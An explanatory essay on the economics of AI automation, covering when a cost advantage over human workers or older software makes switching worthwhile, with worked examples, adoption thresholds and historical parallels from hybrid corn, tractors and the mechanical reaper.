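# How much better than existing methods AI must be for automation to spread

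## The question and the ideas it rests on

Automation is the use of machines or software for tasks that people would otherwise do. It raises a technical question about what a machine can do and an economic question about when a firm gains by using it. Artificial intelligence has quickly widened the range of tasks software can do, from answering customers to writing code. How fast firms hand those tasks over, and how many they eventually hand over, depends on how AI compares with their current methods.

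Suppose a firm's customer service representatives each settle six billing complaints an hour. The median US representative earned $21.53 an hour in 2025, according to O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations. At that wage, each complaint costs the firm $3.59 in wages. Suppose an AI system could settle complaints to the same standard for $3.39 each, including computing and the time staff spend reviewing its answers. The firm would save 20 cents a complaint, or a little under 6 per cent. The question is whether that saving is large enough for the firm to switch.

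Saving 20 cents is a reason to switch, but it may be too small a saving to justify rebuilding a complaints desk. The incumbent method is the way the firm does the task now, in this case with a person. The margin of advantage is how much cheaper or better the new method is once the firm has counted all its costs. The 20 cents is not yet a margin of advantage, because it leaves out the cost of installing the system, retraining staff and rewriting procedures. At the break-even point, the firm would be indifferent between the two methods.

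### Three comparisons

In the billing example, AI competes with a person, as earlier technologies often did. *Automation* (Restrepo 2023), a review of the economics of the subject, includes the examples of threshing machines that replaced farm labor and software that replaced payroll clerks. The firm can save wages and the other costs of employing someone, and these savings recur with every hour of work.

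AI can also replace an older machine. For example, O*NET lists interactive voice response systems, such as recorded menus that tell callers to press one for billing, among the software that customer service representatives work with. Replacing such a menu with a language model (an AI system that has learned from text and can hold a conversation) saves no wages directly, and the menu was probably cheap to run already. Most of the gain therefore has to come from better quality, for instance from answering callers who would otherwise have needed a person.

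A firm may also have to choose between a new AI model and the one before it. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, note that new models have come out every few months. It is easy to mistake a gain over the last model for a gain over a person. Suppose a person settles a complaint for $3.59, and a new model cuts AI's cost per complaint by 5 per cent. If the old model cost $4.40, the new one costs $4.18, and the person is still cheaper. If the old model cost $3.60, the new one costs $3.42 and is now cheaper than the person. For a firm that already runs its complaints desk on the old model, the representative's wage hardly matters. That firm weighs the 5 per cent saving against the trouble of testing and switching software.

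### Jobs as bundles of tasks

These comparisons don't work well for a whole job, because a job contains many kinds of work. Economists therefore treat a job as a bundle of tasks and compare methods one task at a time. Restrepo credits the idea of modeling substitution at this level to 2003 work by David Autor and colleagues. In Restrepo's example, making a car involves designing it, procuring parts, assembling them and welding them. In the model, machines and workers are perfect substitutes within each narrow task. The firm compares the cost of a unit of the task when a worker does it (the wage divided by the worker's output) with the cost when a machine does it, and chooses the cheaper option.

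Researchers usually take their list of tasks from O*NET. Its current release has 1,016 occupation titles and 18,838 task statements. It lists thirteen tasks for customer service representatives, of whom the United States had about 2.8 million in 2024. These tasks include resolving billing complaints by refunding money or adjusting bills, referring unresolved grievances to another department, soliciting sales, and reviewing insurance policies to see whether they cover a loss. A system that handles refunds well may be no use for reviewing insurance policies.

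A single task can include several kinds of work, and AI may do some of them much better than others. Dominski and colleagues give the example of a tax preparer, for whom the task of preparing a return includes gathering the client's documents, computing taxable income, entering the data, reviewing the return, talking to the client and authorizing the submission. They therefore split each of the 19,281 tasks in an older list into three to six subtasks, for a total of 99,157.

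The task view makes simplifications that affect how large an advantage AI needs. Restrepo acknowledges that a machine may need workers to tend it, and that some customers would rather deal with a human. Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026), in *The Directions of Technical Change*, object to treating a job's bundle of tasks as fixed. A software engineer can shift time between writing new code, debugging, documentation and reviewing others' code. A tool that is good at one of these may change how the engineer divides time among all of them.

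### Exposure, adoption and cost

Much of the early research on AI and work measured exposure, meaning which tasks AI could technically do, whether or not using it would be profitable. Dominski and colleagues scored exposure by having language models from three companies rate every subtask. The ratings covered what share of the time AI could save, whether AI could finish the subtask to a professional standard without a person, and whether a person keeps an advantage because the work needs physical presence, trust, legal authority or tacit judgment. Dominski and colleagues call exposure "a statement about capability, not a measure of adoption".

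Adoption is what firms and workers actually do. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) separates the stages of exposure, adoption, task reassignment and changes in employment. The billing firm could adopt an AI system without reassigning tasks by letting representatives use it to draft replies. It could also reassign tasks without cutting jobs by handing the complaints over to the system entirely and moving the representatives to sales.

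The gap between exposure and adoption can be wide. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) compares estimates of the time AI could save with records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Of 7,159 tasks on which AI could save at least a quarter of the time, 5,681 (79.4 per cent) had little or no Claude use. That figure misses work people do with other companies' models, and it doesn't explain the gap. AI may not be cheaper on those tasks once firms count all the costs, or it may be cheaper by too little to make switching worthwhile. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a recent turn in research toward the question of when technically feasible automation becomes profitable.

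Whether automation pays depends on two kinds of cost. Running cost is what each further unit of work costs, including computing and human review, like the $3.39 in the billing example. Fixed cost is what the firm must spend once to build or install the system, however much work it does. If connecting the AI system to the billing records cost $50,000, the firm would need 250,000 complaints to earn that back at 20 cents each, roughly a year's work for twenty full-time representatives. Thompson (2026), in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, a column written with Damian Saccocio, uses bakeries to make the same point. A factory that bakes more than 70 million loaves a year might sensibly install a camera system that checks ingredients for spoilage, but a corner bakery would never recover the cost.

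### Speed and final extent

Firms that face the same costs still don't all switch on the same day. Economists use the word diffusion for the spread of a technology among its possible users over time, and much of their thinking about it goes back to corn. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, studied how American farmers moved from ordinary seed to higher-yielding hybrids. In region after region the share of land under hybrid seed rose slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it approached a limit. Plotted against time, this makes an S-shaped curve. Griliches fitted a logistic function, which has the form

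P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

P(t) is the share of corn acreage under hybrid seed at time t, and K is the ceiling, the share at which the spread stops. The slope b sets the speed, and the constant a shifts the starting date. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, explained that hybrid seed took four years to go from 12 to 88 per cent when the slope was 1.0, and eight years when it was 0.5.

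How fast automation spreads and how far it eventually spreads are separate quantities, and asking "how fast will AI automate work?" tends to conflate them. By 1959 farmers in most of the Corn Belt planted hybrids on close to 100 per cent of their corn land. In the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, the share had leveled off between 30 and 60 per cent. Farmers there had stopped switching to hybrids because the seed did not pay on their poorer land.

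Hybrid corn outyielded the old varieties by about 15 to 20 per cent nearly everywhere, so the gain in bushels was larger where yields were already high. Griliches found that farmers switched faster where this absolute gain was larger. One reason he gave is that people notice a large difference sooner. The ceiling on adoption could also move, for instance when better hybrids came along. Those hybrids are the closest parallel in the corn case to a new AI model.

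The findings on corn may not carry over to offices. Farmers could try the new seed on a few acres, and almost none planted a whole crop with it the first time. They also didn't have to redesign the farm to plant it. In addition, the curve describes how a technology spreads better than it explains why. Griliches later admitted that he was not entirely happy with a formula that explains adoption by the passage of time, and had tried an alternative that tied the rate of adoption directly to profit.

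With AI, there is another step before the diffusion curve begins. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates the invention of a method, such as the large language model, from the development of products that use it, such as an AI code editor, and places diffusion after both. A better model therefore does not, by itself, give users a better product.

### Two answers

One answer to the firm with 20 cents at stake is that any cost advantage is enough. Firms minimize cost, and a competitor can undercut a firm that ignores a saving. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models a producer who gives a task to AI exactly when AI's full cost for an acceptable result, including retries and human correction, is no higher than a person's, so there is no minimum margin. Banerjee and colleagues reach a similar rule by assuming that splitting a task costs a weighted average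 of what each worker or AI system would cost, plus a penalty for risk. Splitting then never costs less than using the cheapest option alone, so that option gets the entire task, even if it is only a cent cheaper.

In both models, switching to AI is easy. Esposito and Zhang assume that the infrastructure for deploying AI already exists, and point out that otherwise the present value of future savings would have to cover its cost. Banerjee and colleagues assume that switching costs are negligible when they analyze what happens as AI gets cheaper.

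Hanson (2001), in *Economic growth given machine intelligence*, makes a historical argument on the same side. He observes that expensive computers did only the tasks where they had a strong advantage over people, and argues that cheaper ones take over tasks where their advantage is weak. If that is right, the huge advantages of early computers reflect their price, and we can infer little from them about any minimum advantage that firms demand. Small improvements could then lead to much more automation. Koren and colleagues find in their model that once a tool is close to being worth using, slight gains in capability greatly widen its adoption. But they also show that a tool can outdo a worker at a particular mix of tasks and still not be worth using, because supervising it takes up the worker's time and the job may have little need for more of what the tool produces.

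The opposing answer is that AI must be much better than existing methods, because change is costly and tasks depend on one another. A rule of thumb among startup founders is that it must be ten times better. The standard historical example is the electric motor, which, as Esposito and Zhang recount, required factories to redesign their layouts and production processes. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a single workflow, where a firm gets the returns from better AI only after it reorganizes the steps.

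*Automation As Colonization Wave* (Hanson 2019) compares the spread of automation to settlers moving across a continent. Land is easier to settle when neighboring land is already settled, and a task is easier to automate when the tasks around it have been standardized and their information formalized. Automation can therefore take decades to spread even if the technology doesn't improve. The writer Gwern, introducing the piece, adds that companies use humans as their basic building block, so someone must rethink the company before the new possibilities are of much use.

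Some of this disagreement is about which costs to count. If we count every cost of change, any positive advantage is enough, more or less by definition. The remaining dispute is over how big the visible saving, the 20 cents, must be to exceed those costs. A small advantage may also determine how far automation eventually spreads, while the cost of change determines how long that takes.

The two answers differ on what a series of small improvements would do. Suppose each new model cuts the cost of handling a complaint by another 5 per cent. If any advantage is enough, each release makes AI worth using for a few more tasks, and automation spreads gradually. If the work is interdependent and expensive to rearrange, most releases change very little, until one makes it worth reorganising the complaints desk and several tasks move to AI together.

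## When a slightly cheaper method is enough

If the billing firm had nothing to install and no desk to reorganize, saving 20 cents a complaint would be reason enough to switch. The model in Esposito and Zhang describes roughly this situation. It separates the quantities that determine whether switching is worthwhile and gives the weight of each.

### The running-cost rule

In the model, a person needs one hour for each task and earns a wage of w. AI needs some computing and a little of a person's time. The computing comes to k/γ units at a price of p per unit. Here k is the amount of computing the task demands, retries included, and γ (gamma) is the efficiency of AI, so doubling γ halves the computing that a task needs. A person then spends v hours reviewing and correcting the output until it is acceptable, which costs wv. Both methods end in the same accepted result, so the firm only has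 to compare costs. It gives the task to AI when

pk/γ + wv ≤ w

Subtracting wv from both sides leaves pk/γ ≤ (1 − v)w. In words, computing must cost no more than the part of the wage that remains after review. Multiplying by γ/p then gives the largest k for which AI pays:

k* = γ(1 − v)w/p

Tasks with a k at or below this cutoff go to AI, and the rest stay with people.

Suppose the wage is $40 an hour and review takes fifteen minutes. Then v is 0.25, review costs $10, and automation saves money if computing costs less than $30. With no fixed cost to recover, the firm switches even if computing costs $29.99.

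A 20 per cent fall in the price of computing raises the cutoff by 25 per cent, as does a 25 per cent gain in efficiency. A 10 per cent wage rise raises it by 10 per cent, even though the reviewer gets the raise too. The effect of cutting review time, v, depends on how long review already takes. Cutting v from 0.25 to 0.20 raises the cutoff by only about 7 per cent, but cutting it from 0.9 to 0.8 doubles the cutoff, because the share of the wage left to spend on computing doubles from 10 to 20 per cent. If review takes the full hour, automation saves no money even when computing is free.

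The price p also depends on what other firms do. Esposito and Zhang assume that suppliers can expand computing only at rising cost. When many firms adopt AI at once, they bid up p, and people keep doing some tasks that would otherwise have crossed the cutoff.

### When a worse result can win

A firm can get good output from a cheap, mediocre AI system by throwing away the bad attempts, so the rule can cover such a system even though both methods must deliver the same accepted output. Estrada (2026), in *McKinsey*, reports a rule of thumb about AI agents (systems that work through a task in many steps) from Lari Hämäläinen, a senior partner at the consulting firm. If a task takes a person an hour and checking the agent's attempt takes six minutes, the agent could begin to create value at a success rate above 10 per cent.

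The arithmetic is simple. Let s be the success rate, c the computing cost of one attempt and r the cost of checking it. The firm always pays c + r, and when the attempt fails it also pays a person to do the task from scratch. One attempt is worth making when

c + r + (1 − s)w < w, or equivalently c + r < sw

At $40 an hour, a six-minute check costs $4, so if computing is free, the agent must succeed more than one time in ten to save money. If computing costs $1 an attempt, it must succeed more than 12.5 per cent of the time. An agent that fails half the time cuts the average cost of the task from $40 to $25. That failure rate is more acceptable in an agent than it would be to most firms in a person, because each failed attempt wastes $5 rather than an hour's pay.

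AI is less likely to save money when checking is slow. If a check takes 45 minutes, the agent must succeed more than 75 per cent of the time to save money, even if computing is free. The rule of thumb also holds only if the reviewer catches every failure. If one task in a hundred goes out with a mistake that costs $2,000 to fix, the average cost of a task rises by $20, which is more than the $15 saved by using the agent that works half the time.

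A firm might also deliver the worse result and accept that it is worth less. If a worker's wage is $40 and the AI version needs $10 of review, switching to AI can save at most $30, even if computing is free. If customers value the AI version $15 less, AI is more profitable once computing costs less than $15. If they value it $35 less, no cut in computing prices is enough, and the output has to improve.

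Firms already make this kind of trade when they choose between AI models. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that US businesses using the spending platform Ramp steered employees toward cheaper models. The share of their AI usage that went to the most advanced models fell from about 53 per cent in early August 2026 to 45 per cent by September.

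### How many tasks cross the cutoff

The rule applies to one task at a time, but how much work shifts to AI as it improves also depends on how tasks are distributed around the cutoff, k*. Esposito and Zhang write G(k) for the share of tasks that demand k or less, so the share that AI does is G(k*). A small rise in k* shifts a lot of work to AI if many tasks lie just above it, and almost none if few do.

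With the same $40 wage and $30 limit, a 20 per cent fall in computing prices means that computing that used to cost $37.50 now costs $30. Tasks that used to cost between $30 and $37.50 therefore move to AI. If costs run evenly on a log scale from $3 to $300, so that as many tasks cost between $3 and $30 as between $30 and $300, the share that moves is ln(37.5/30) / ln(300/3), or about 5 per cent of all tasks. If costs instead run evenly from $28 to $34, AI was already doing a third of the tasks before the price cut, and the cut moves the other two thirds. The table adds a third case and a second price cut.

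| Computing cost per task before any price cut | Share done by AI at first | After one 20% cut | After two 20% cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 to $300, even on a log scale | 50% | 55% | 60% |
| $28 to $34, even | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| $40 to $46, even | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In the last row, the first price cut moves no work and a second cut of the same size moves all of it, so someone who saw only the first might reasonably conclude that small improvements don't matter. In the top row, moving all the work would take eleven such cuts, each with much the same effect as the one before.

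Nobody seems to have good measurements of the real spread, and Esposito and Zhang choose one for their simulations. Hämäläinen said in Estrada's report that using an agent for the same task can cost up to 30 times more on one run than on another, which hints at a wide range. But firms would presumably base their decisions on a task's average cost, which varies less than the cost of single runs. Thompson describes AI as improving "like a rising tide", steadily and across most tasks at once. That describes how γ moves, and the last row of the table shows that a steady rise in γ can still produce a sudden switch. A sudden switch within one occupation is plausible even if the economy as a whole changes slowly, since the tasks within an occupation probably resemble one another more than tasks in general do.

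### Horses and tractors

Horses are the favorite historical example of a sudden switch. Andy Jones argues in *Horses* that engines improved steadily for a long time without displacing horses, then replaced them quickly. The worry is that AI will do the same to people. The steadily improving engines eventually reached the cutoff for many kinds of horse work at about the same time.

We can check this against the farm tractor. *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (Manuelli and Seshadri, 2014) studies American farms between 1910 and 1960. The farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million by 1960. Tractors spread slowly at first and much faster after 1940.

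Adjusted for inflation, a mid-size tractor cost about as much in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s. If price were all that mattered, farmers should have bought tractors as fast in the 1920s as they did later, so many economists concluded that something was holding them back. Manuelli and Seshadri cite Sally Clarke's estimate that in the Corn Belt in 1929, for every farmer who had a tractor, there was another who should have bought one and hadn't.

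Manuelli and Seshadri offer two other reasons. The first is that tractors got better. Their quality index, built from the prices and features of almost every model made between 1919 and 1955, more than doubled while the average real price rose only modestly. The second is wages. Real farm wages stagnated until about 1930, halved by 1934, and then doubled between 1940 and 1950. Horses needed more labor than tractors, so higher wages raised the cost of farming with horses more. The AI rule works the same way, because a wage rise adds its full amount to the cost of a person and only a fraction v of it to the cost of AI.

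To test the explanation, they built a model in which farmers rent all their equipment and choose the most profitable mix each year, with nothing to delay a switch. Given the recorded prices, wages and interest rates, the model reproduced the S-shaped spread of tractors. With wages held at their 1910 level, it predicted about 30 per cent too few tractors in the late 1950s. With tractor quality held at its 1910 level, it predicted far too few in every decade, especially after 1940. Holding the price of horses at its 1910 level made hardly any difference, because the animal itself was a small part of the cost of working with horses.

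Diesel locomotives may have spread in a similar way. An American company built the first one in 1924, but railroads didn't adopt them widely until the 1940s and 1950s. By then the engines had improved, and wartime wages had made steam locomotives, which needed more labor, expensive to run.

This is decent but imperfect evidence for the running-cost rule. Manuelli and Seshadri tuned the model to match the numbers of horses and tractors relative to farm output in 1910 and 1960, so only the path between those years is a real test. They also used five-year average prices, which they admit partly stands in for the adjustment costs that the model leaves out. Horses also disappear faster after 1940 in the model than they actually did, so the old method lasted longer than a comparison of costs alone would predict.

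Tractors also improved in the range of jobs they could do, not only in cost per unit of work. In *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, Gross finds that tractors spread rapidly in a narrow set of uses, and more widely only once they became general-purpose. Early tractors could plow a field but couldn't cultivate between rows of growing crops. A farmer who still had to keep horses for cultivating saved less by plowing with a tractor, and a slightly cheaper tractor wouldn't have removed the need for horses.

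The analogy holds in that long improvement was followed by faster replacement, although on farms the replacement took a few decades, and both wages and better engines drove it. The main difference is that the wage that made horses too expensive went to the farm worker who drove them, and a cheaper horse would have made little difference. When AI competes with a person, that person's own wage is the main cost of the existing method. If demand for the person's work falls, the wage can fall too, which lowers the cutoff and slows the switch.

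People can also move to other tasks. Horses did this for a while. When railways took over long-distance haulage, horses had more work carrying goods to and from the stations. But cars and tractors could eventually do nearly everything a horse could. Whether the same happens to people depends on how much of their work AI becomes able to do, and the farm data can't show that.

### What AI computing costs now

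Companies sell access to language models by the token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. Estrada's report says OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $60 per million output tokens in 2023, and models of about the same ability now cost a fraction of that. Ramp reports that in April 2026 its business customers, across their usual mix of input and output, paid $0.07 per million tokens for GPT-5-nano, a small model, and $1.42 for the much more capable GPT-5.5. According to Roytburg, the average across all models fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September. It then fell another 21 per cent in a month, according to Ramp's chief economist (Kharazian 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*).

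A token price alone doesn't give the cost of a task, because tasks differ enormously in how many tokens they use. OpenRouter passes customers' requests on to models from dozens of companies, and it classifies each customer account key as agentic or human based on its activity. Its *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the average agentic request carried 86,200 tokens and the average agentic conversation ran to 112 turns. If each turn is one request, a conversation uses about 9.7 million tokens. That would cost $1.16 at the $0.12 per million that agentic users were paying in early November. At Ramp's April rates, the same tokens would have cost about 68 cents on GPT-5-nano and $13.70 on GPT-5.5.

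These figures are rough because they multiply averages, a conversation is not the same as a task, and a weaker model might need more turns. Still, if one such conversation replaced an hour of work that costs $40, even the highest figure would be well under the $30 limit. For tasks like this, review time probably matters more than the price of computing. Halving a computing bill of $1.16 saves 58 cents, which is less than the cost of a minute of the reviewer's time. Further price cuts should matter mostly for tasks that use far more computing.

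### Why bills rise while prices fall

Between early January and late November 2026, the average price per token on OpenRouter fell by 84 per cent, but customers bought 52 times as many tokens and spent 8.4 times as much. Agents account for much of this growth. Their share of all tokens rose from 19 per cent in December 2025 to 79 per cent in November 2026. An agent typically sends its earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at every step, so the model processes the same material dozens or even hundreds of times.

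That rereading also makes the fall in prices look larger than it is for a whole task. Providers keep repeated text in a cache, and a new input token costs nearly eight times as much as a cached one. The price agentic users paid per million tokens fell from $1.00 in early January to $0.12 in November, while the price for human users only halved, from $0.82 to $0.41. The 84 per cent fall in the price of the average token therefore doesn't mean that a task became 84 per cent cheaper. In the terms of the rule, p fell while many users moved to ways of working that need more computing.

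Some of the extra computing goes to work that nobody did before. Hämäläinen's example is software, where agents repeatedly inspect and rewrite entire codebases and produce far more code than a human developer would typically touch. Landymore (2026), in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, mentions an Nvidia executive who spent more on AI for a research team than on the team's pay. The running-cost rule compares two ways of doing the same task, so it is little help in judging this kind of spending. Daly (2026), in *Why AI Spending Is Soaring*, also points out that usage-based charges have replaced fixed licenses, so heavier use now raises the bill directly.

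AI spending varies far more between firms than the averages show. In October, the top 1 per cent of firms on Ramp spent a median of $10,200 per employee per month on AI, according to Kharazian, while the median firm spent $16.32. In June, the equivalent figures were $7,500 and $11.38, according to *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month* (Dina, 2026). The median customer service representative earns about $3,700 a month for full-time work. The heaviest users spend nearly three times that amount on AI per employee each month, while the median firm spends less than the representative earns in an hour.

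Bills are also rising much more slowly than before. Total AI spending on Ramp grew by only 1.65 per cent in October. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) quotes Kharazian as saying that the companies that use AI most are slowing their spending fastest. But the monthly numbers are noisy. The top 1 per cent cut spending per employee by nearly 10 per cent in August and raised it by 9 per cent in October. Some firms now limit spending, and Landymore reports a cap of $1,500 a month per employee at Uber.

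Kharazian's data on customer success and support teams are directly relevant to the complaints desk. These teams' share of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8 per cent in June to 13.3 per cent in October. Kharazian thinks customer service chatbots may be the cause. We would expect such a jump if a group of similar tasks had crossed the cutoff together, but better products or a few large buyers could also produce it.

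Prices might not stay this low. Phillips attributes part of the fall to a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and notes that renting the chips that run AI has become more expensive this year while token prices have fallen. If providers raise their prices, AI could stop being cheaper for tasks near the cutoff. Where computing costs $29 against a limit of $30, a 4 per cent increase would make the person cheaper again, but the $1.16 conversation would still be cheaper than the person after a twentyfold increase.

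## Fixed costs and the scale of use

The running-cost rule leaves out whatever a firm spends before the system settles its first complaint. Suppose the billing firm pays $100,000 to set up its AI system, which then lasts five years. Suppose also that the firm discounts future savings at 10 per cent a year, so that $110 next year is worth $100 today. The $100,000 then works like a loan that the firm repays in five equal yearly installments of

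A = rF / (1 − (1 + r)^(−T))

where F is the fixed cost, r the discount rate and T the life of the system in years. With these numbers, A is about $26,400. After the cost of computing and review, the system has to save that much every year just to break even.

A firm that spends $30,000 a year on wages for the task would have to save 88 per cent of them. That leaves $3,600 for computing and review, so running AI would have to cost about an eighth as much as employing a person, which is close to the founders' tenfold rule of thumb. A firm that spends $3 million a year on the same task would pay the same price for the system but would need to save only 0.9 per cent of those wages.

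We can also work out how big a complaints desk must be for a given saving to be enough. A full-time representative who settles six complaints an hour handles about 12,500 a year. The table starts from the original saving of 20 cents, then cuts AI's running cost by 5 per cent at a time.

| AI's running cost per complaint | Saving per complaint | Smallest desk that breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| $3.39 | $0.20 | 10.6 representatives |
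| $3.22 | $0.37 | 5.7 representatives |
| $3.06 | $0.53 | 4.0 representatives |
| $2.91 | $0.68 | 3.1 representatives |

The first cut nearly halves the minimum size because it nearly doubles a small saving. Later cuts have less effect, and even a system that cost nothing to run would have to do more than half of one representative's work to be worth adopting. Small improvements in AI therefore spread automation from large firms to smaller ones. The amount of work automated at each step depends on how much of it is done in firms of the size just reached.

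### The reaper and the size of the farm

The economic historian Paul David made this argument about the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine for cutting grain. The inventor Obed Hussey sold his first reaper in 1833, but American farmers didn't buy them in large numbers until the mid-1850s. As Guinnane and Wright (2023) recount in *Paul A. David*, David reasoned that a reaper saved labor on every acre it cut, so it paid for itself only on a farm above a certain acreage of grain. Over those twenty years, farmers moved closer to that threshold by clearing more land, while cheaper reapers and higher harvest wages lowered it. His explanation didn't depend on farmers being ignorant or cautious.

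*Pre-Frontier Reaper Adoption in the Shenandoah* reports David's figures second-hand. At the start of the 1850s, a farm needed about 46 acres of wheat to justify a reaper. The average farm was 21 acres short of the threshold between 1849 and 1853, and 5 acres short over the next four years. Many larger farms would have crossed the threshold while the average farm was still below it.

On this account, a farmer with 20 acres who kept cutting by hand made the right choice. In *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness*, David later extended the point to tractors, petrochemical plants and industrial robots, and argued that slow adoption doesn't prove bad management. He cites research on British industry in which new methods spread more slowly where firms were typically small and the investment took longer to pay back.

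But a farmer didn't have to own a reaper to use one. Olmstead (1975), in *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture, 1833–1870*, sampled the ledgers of the McCormick company, a leading manufacturer, and found that joint buyers bought 24 per cent of its reapers in 1854 and 23 per cent in 1859. Other owners hired their machines out to neighbors. Hiring a mower cost 62.5 cents an acre in 1858, so a farmer could have had 20 acres mown for $12.50. As Rhodes (2016) explains in *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper*, Olmstead's point was that the break-even calculation should include all the grain a machine cuts, even if it grows on several farms.

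Some of Olmstead's other evidence makes reapers look harder to afford. A machine lasted about five years, according to sources from the period, and one manufacturer's credit terms in 1860 implied an interest rate of 29 per cent. To cover its cost, a $135 machine would have to save about $36 a year at 10 per cent interest and $54 at 29 per cent, so the higher rate raises the threshold by half. A small firm that borrows at high rates to install AI also needs larger annual savings to recover the cost.

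In *Beyond the Threshold*, Olmstead and Rhode (1995) found a surprising number of small farmers among the early buyers. They concluded that local markets for reaping services had sped up adoption, and questioned whether a threshold for each farm was a useful idea.

That seems too strong. Guinnane and Wright point out that in the 1860 census, larger farms still used machinery more intensively. Pomfret (1974), in *The Introduction of the Mechanical Reaper in Canada 1850-70*, applied the threshold to the full range of farm sizes instead of the average, and his predictions followed the actual spread of reapers. He found no evidence that sharing invalidated the model in Canada. Improvements to the machine mattered most, and the scale of farming mattered more than wages and prices. He also found that once many farms were close to the threshold, changes in prices or farm size that had previously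 made little difference led to many more reapers.

Adopting a machine can also change the scale of use. Olmstead and Rhode found in *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture* that larger farms adopted tractors more readily and that tractors in turn made farms larger. A firm just below the break-even scale for AI might therefore be right to buy a system if it could use it to take on more work.

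### A threshold for computer vision

Svanberg, Li and colleagues published the first full estimate of this kind for AI in 2024, in *Beyond AI Exposure*. They studied computer vision, software that interprets images, because researchers understood its costs better than those of language models. They went through O*NET by hand and found 414 tasks in US businesses outside farming that a vision system might do. They then used an online survey to ask people familiar with each job how accurate a worker has to be, and estimated how much data and computing a system would need to match that accuracy. The cost rises steeply as the required accuracy increases.

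To this they added $1,765,000 for engineers to build the system and $242,840 a year to maintain it. Maintenance doesn't depend on how much work the system does, so it raises the break-even scale just as the building cost does. They assumed that running the system costs at most $800 a year for each full-time worker replaced. They then compared the total over five years with what each firm pays people to do the task. They call the point where the two are equal the minimum viable scale, which is David's threshold applied to software.

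The corner bakery in Thompson's column comes from this study. Five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6 per cent of their time checking whether ingredients have spoiled, which costs the bakery $14,400 a year. At the study's discount rate of 5 per cent, five years of that work is worth about $65,000 today. The engineering needed to automate the checks would alone cost about $2.9 million, so the bakery would need roughly 220 bakers for the savings to cover it.

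Most firms are in the bakery's position. Svanberg and colleagues found that 36 per cent of jobs included at least one vision task, but only 8 per cent included one worth automating. Vision tasks made up 1.6 per cent of US compensation, and automation would have been cost-effective for 23 per cent of that amount. A firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. Even a firm the size of Walmart was too small to profitably automate about 15 per cent of its vision work.

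A small improvement in AI would hardly change the result. If a vision system were worth twice as much to the firm as the worker it replaced, the share worth automating would rise from 23 to only 30 per cent. If systems became 50 per cent cheaper every year from 2022, the share would reach half only in 2026. Both results suggest that halving the cost adds about seven percentage points, so a 5 per cent cut would add only about half a point. The value of the work varies so widely that no single price cut makes much of it worth automating at once. Some tasks in small firms don't justify a system that costs $1,000, while others in large firms justify one that costs more than $100 million.

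These numbers are rough. The engineering costs come from a case study of a single trend-forecasting project that did not involve images. About 40 per cent of the tasks need more accuracy than any system in the cost data had reached, so Svanberg and colleagues had to extrapolate. When they varied these assumptions one at a time, for instance by cutting engineering costs by 80 per cent, the share never rose above 33 per cent. They also compared their measures with US unemployment records for 2010 to 2020. The measures explained 10.9 per cent of the variation, but an older measure that leaves out the cost of AI explained 10.7 per cent, so the comparison is little help in judging the cost model.

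Svanberg and colleagues also assume that a system must match a worker's accuracy, reasoning that a firm would fire a person who did worse. This assumption is more questionable, because an agent that fails half the time can still save money if its work is quick to check. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* has since examined systems that do only part of a task.

### Sharing the system

Firms can share a vision system, much as farmers shared reapers. Svanberg and colleagues estimate that if one system did each task for the whole US economy, tasks accounting for 88 per cent of the wages paid for vision work would be worth automating, up from 23 per cent without sharing. Sharing only within each industry would achieve most of that gain. Both estimates assume the same technology and wages, so the difference comes entirely from spreading the fixed cost over more work.

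The 88 per cent is an upper limit, because it leaves out the cost of selling and administering the service. A system that finds broken bones in X-rays might not find tumors in ultrasound images, even though O*NET groups the two tasks together. Firms may refuse to share the images that a common system needs for training. Someone also has to persuade each firm to sign up, and Svanberg and colleagues cite success rates as low as 20 per cent in selling software to businesses. In their simulations, shared services produce a lot of automation within a decade if their scale grows by 20 per cent a year, but take decades to reach their potential at 5 per cent.

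*The last mile problem in AI*, a Brookings paper by members of the same team, builds a wider argument on these results. In delivery networks, the last mile is the final stretch to each customer, often the most expensive part per customer. The paper uses the term for the work of fitting a general AI system to one firm's products, records and standards. Few firms take on that kind of work. The paper cites research showing that 250 firms accounted for 85 per cent of US private spending on software developed in-house between 2009 and 2018.

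Brookings predicts that automation will come in two phases. In the first, firms will automate the tasks that are already profitable to automate, causing significant disruption. In the second, they will automate each remaining task once systems become cheaper or someone offers a shared service. A better model has the same effect as a cheaper one here, because developers could already reach almost any level of performance if they spent enough, and a better model lowers that cost.

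The cost that falls most slowly matters most in the second phase. Suppose computing and engineering each start as half the cost of a system, and computing gets 50 per cent cheaper every year while the cost of engineering stays the same. The total cost falls by 25 per cent in the first year, 17 per cent in the second and 10 per cent in the third, and cheaper computing makes little difference after that.

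Brookings expects job losses in the second phase to stay below normal turnover. Even if vision systems become 50 per cent cheaper every year, workers in the simulations lose 6 to 8 per cent of the pay for vision tasks each year at the peak. By comparison, US private employers eliminated about 11 per cent of jobs a year between 2017 and 2019 and created slightly more. Firms in the simulations automate a task in the year it becomes profitable, so actual losses would probably be more spread out.

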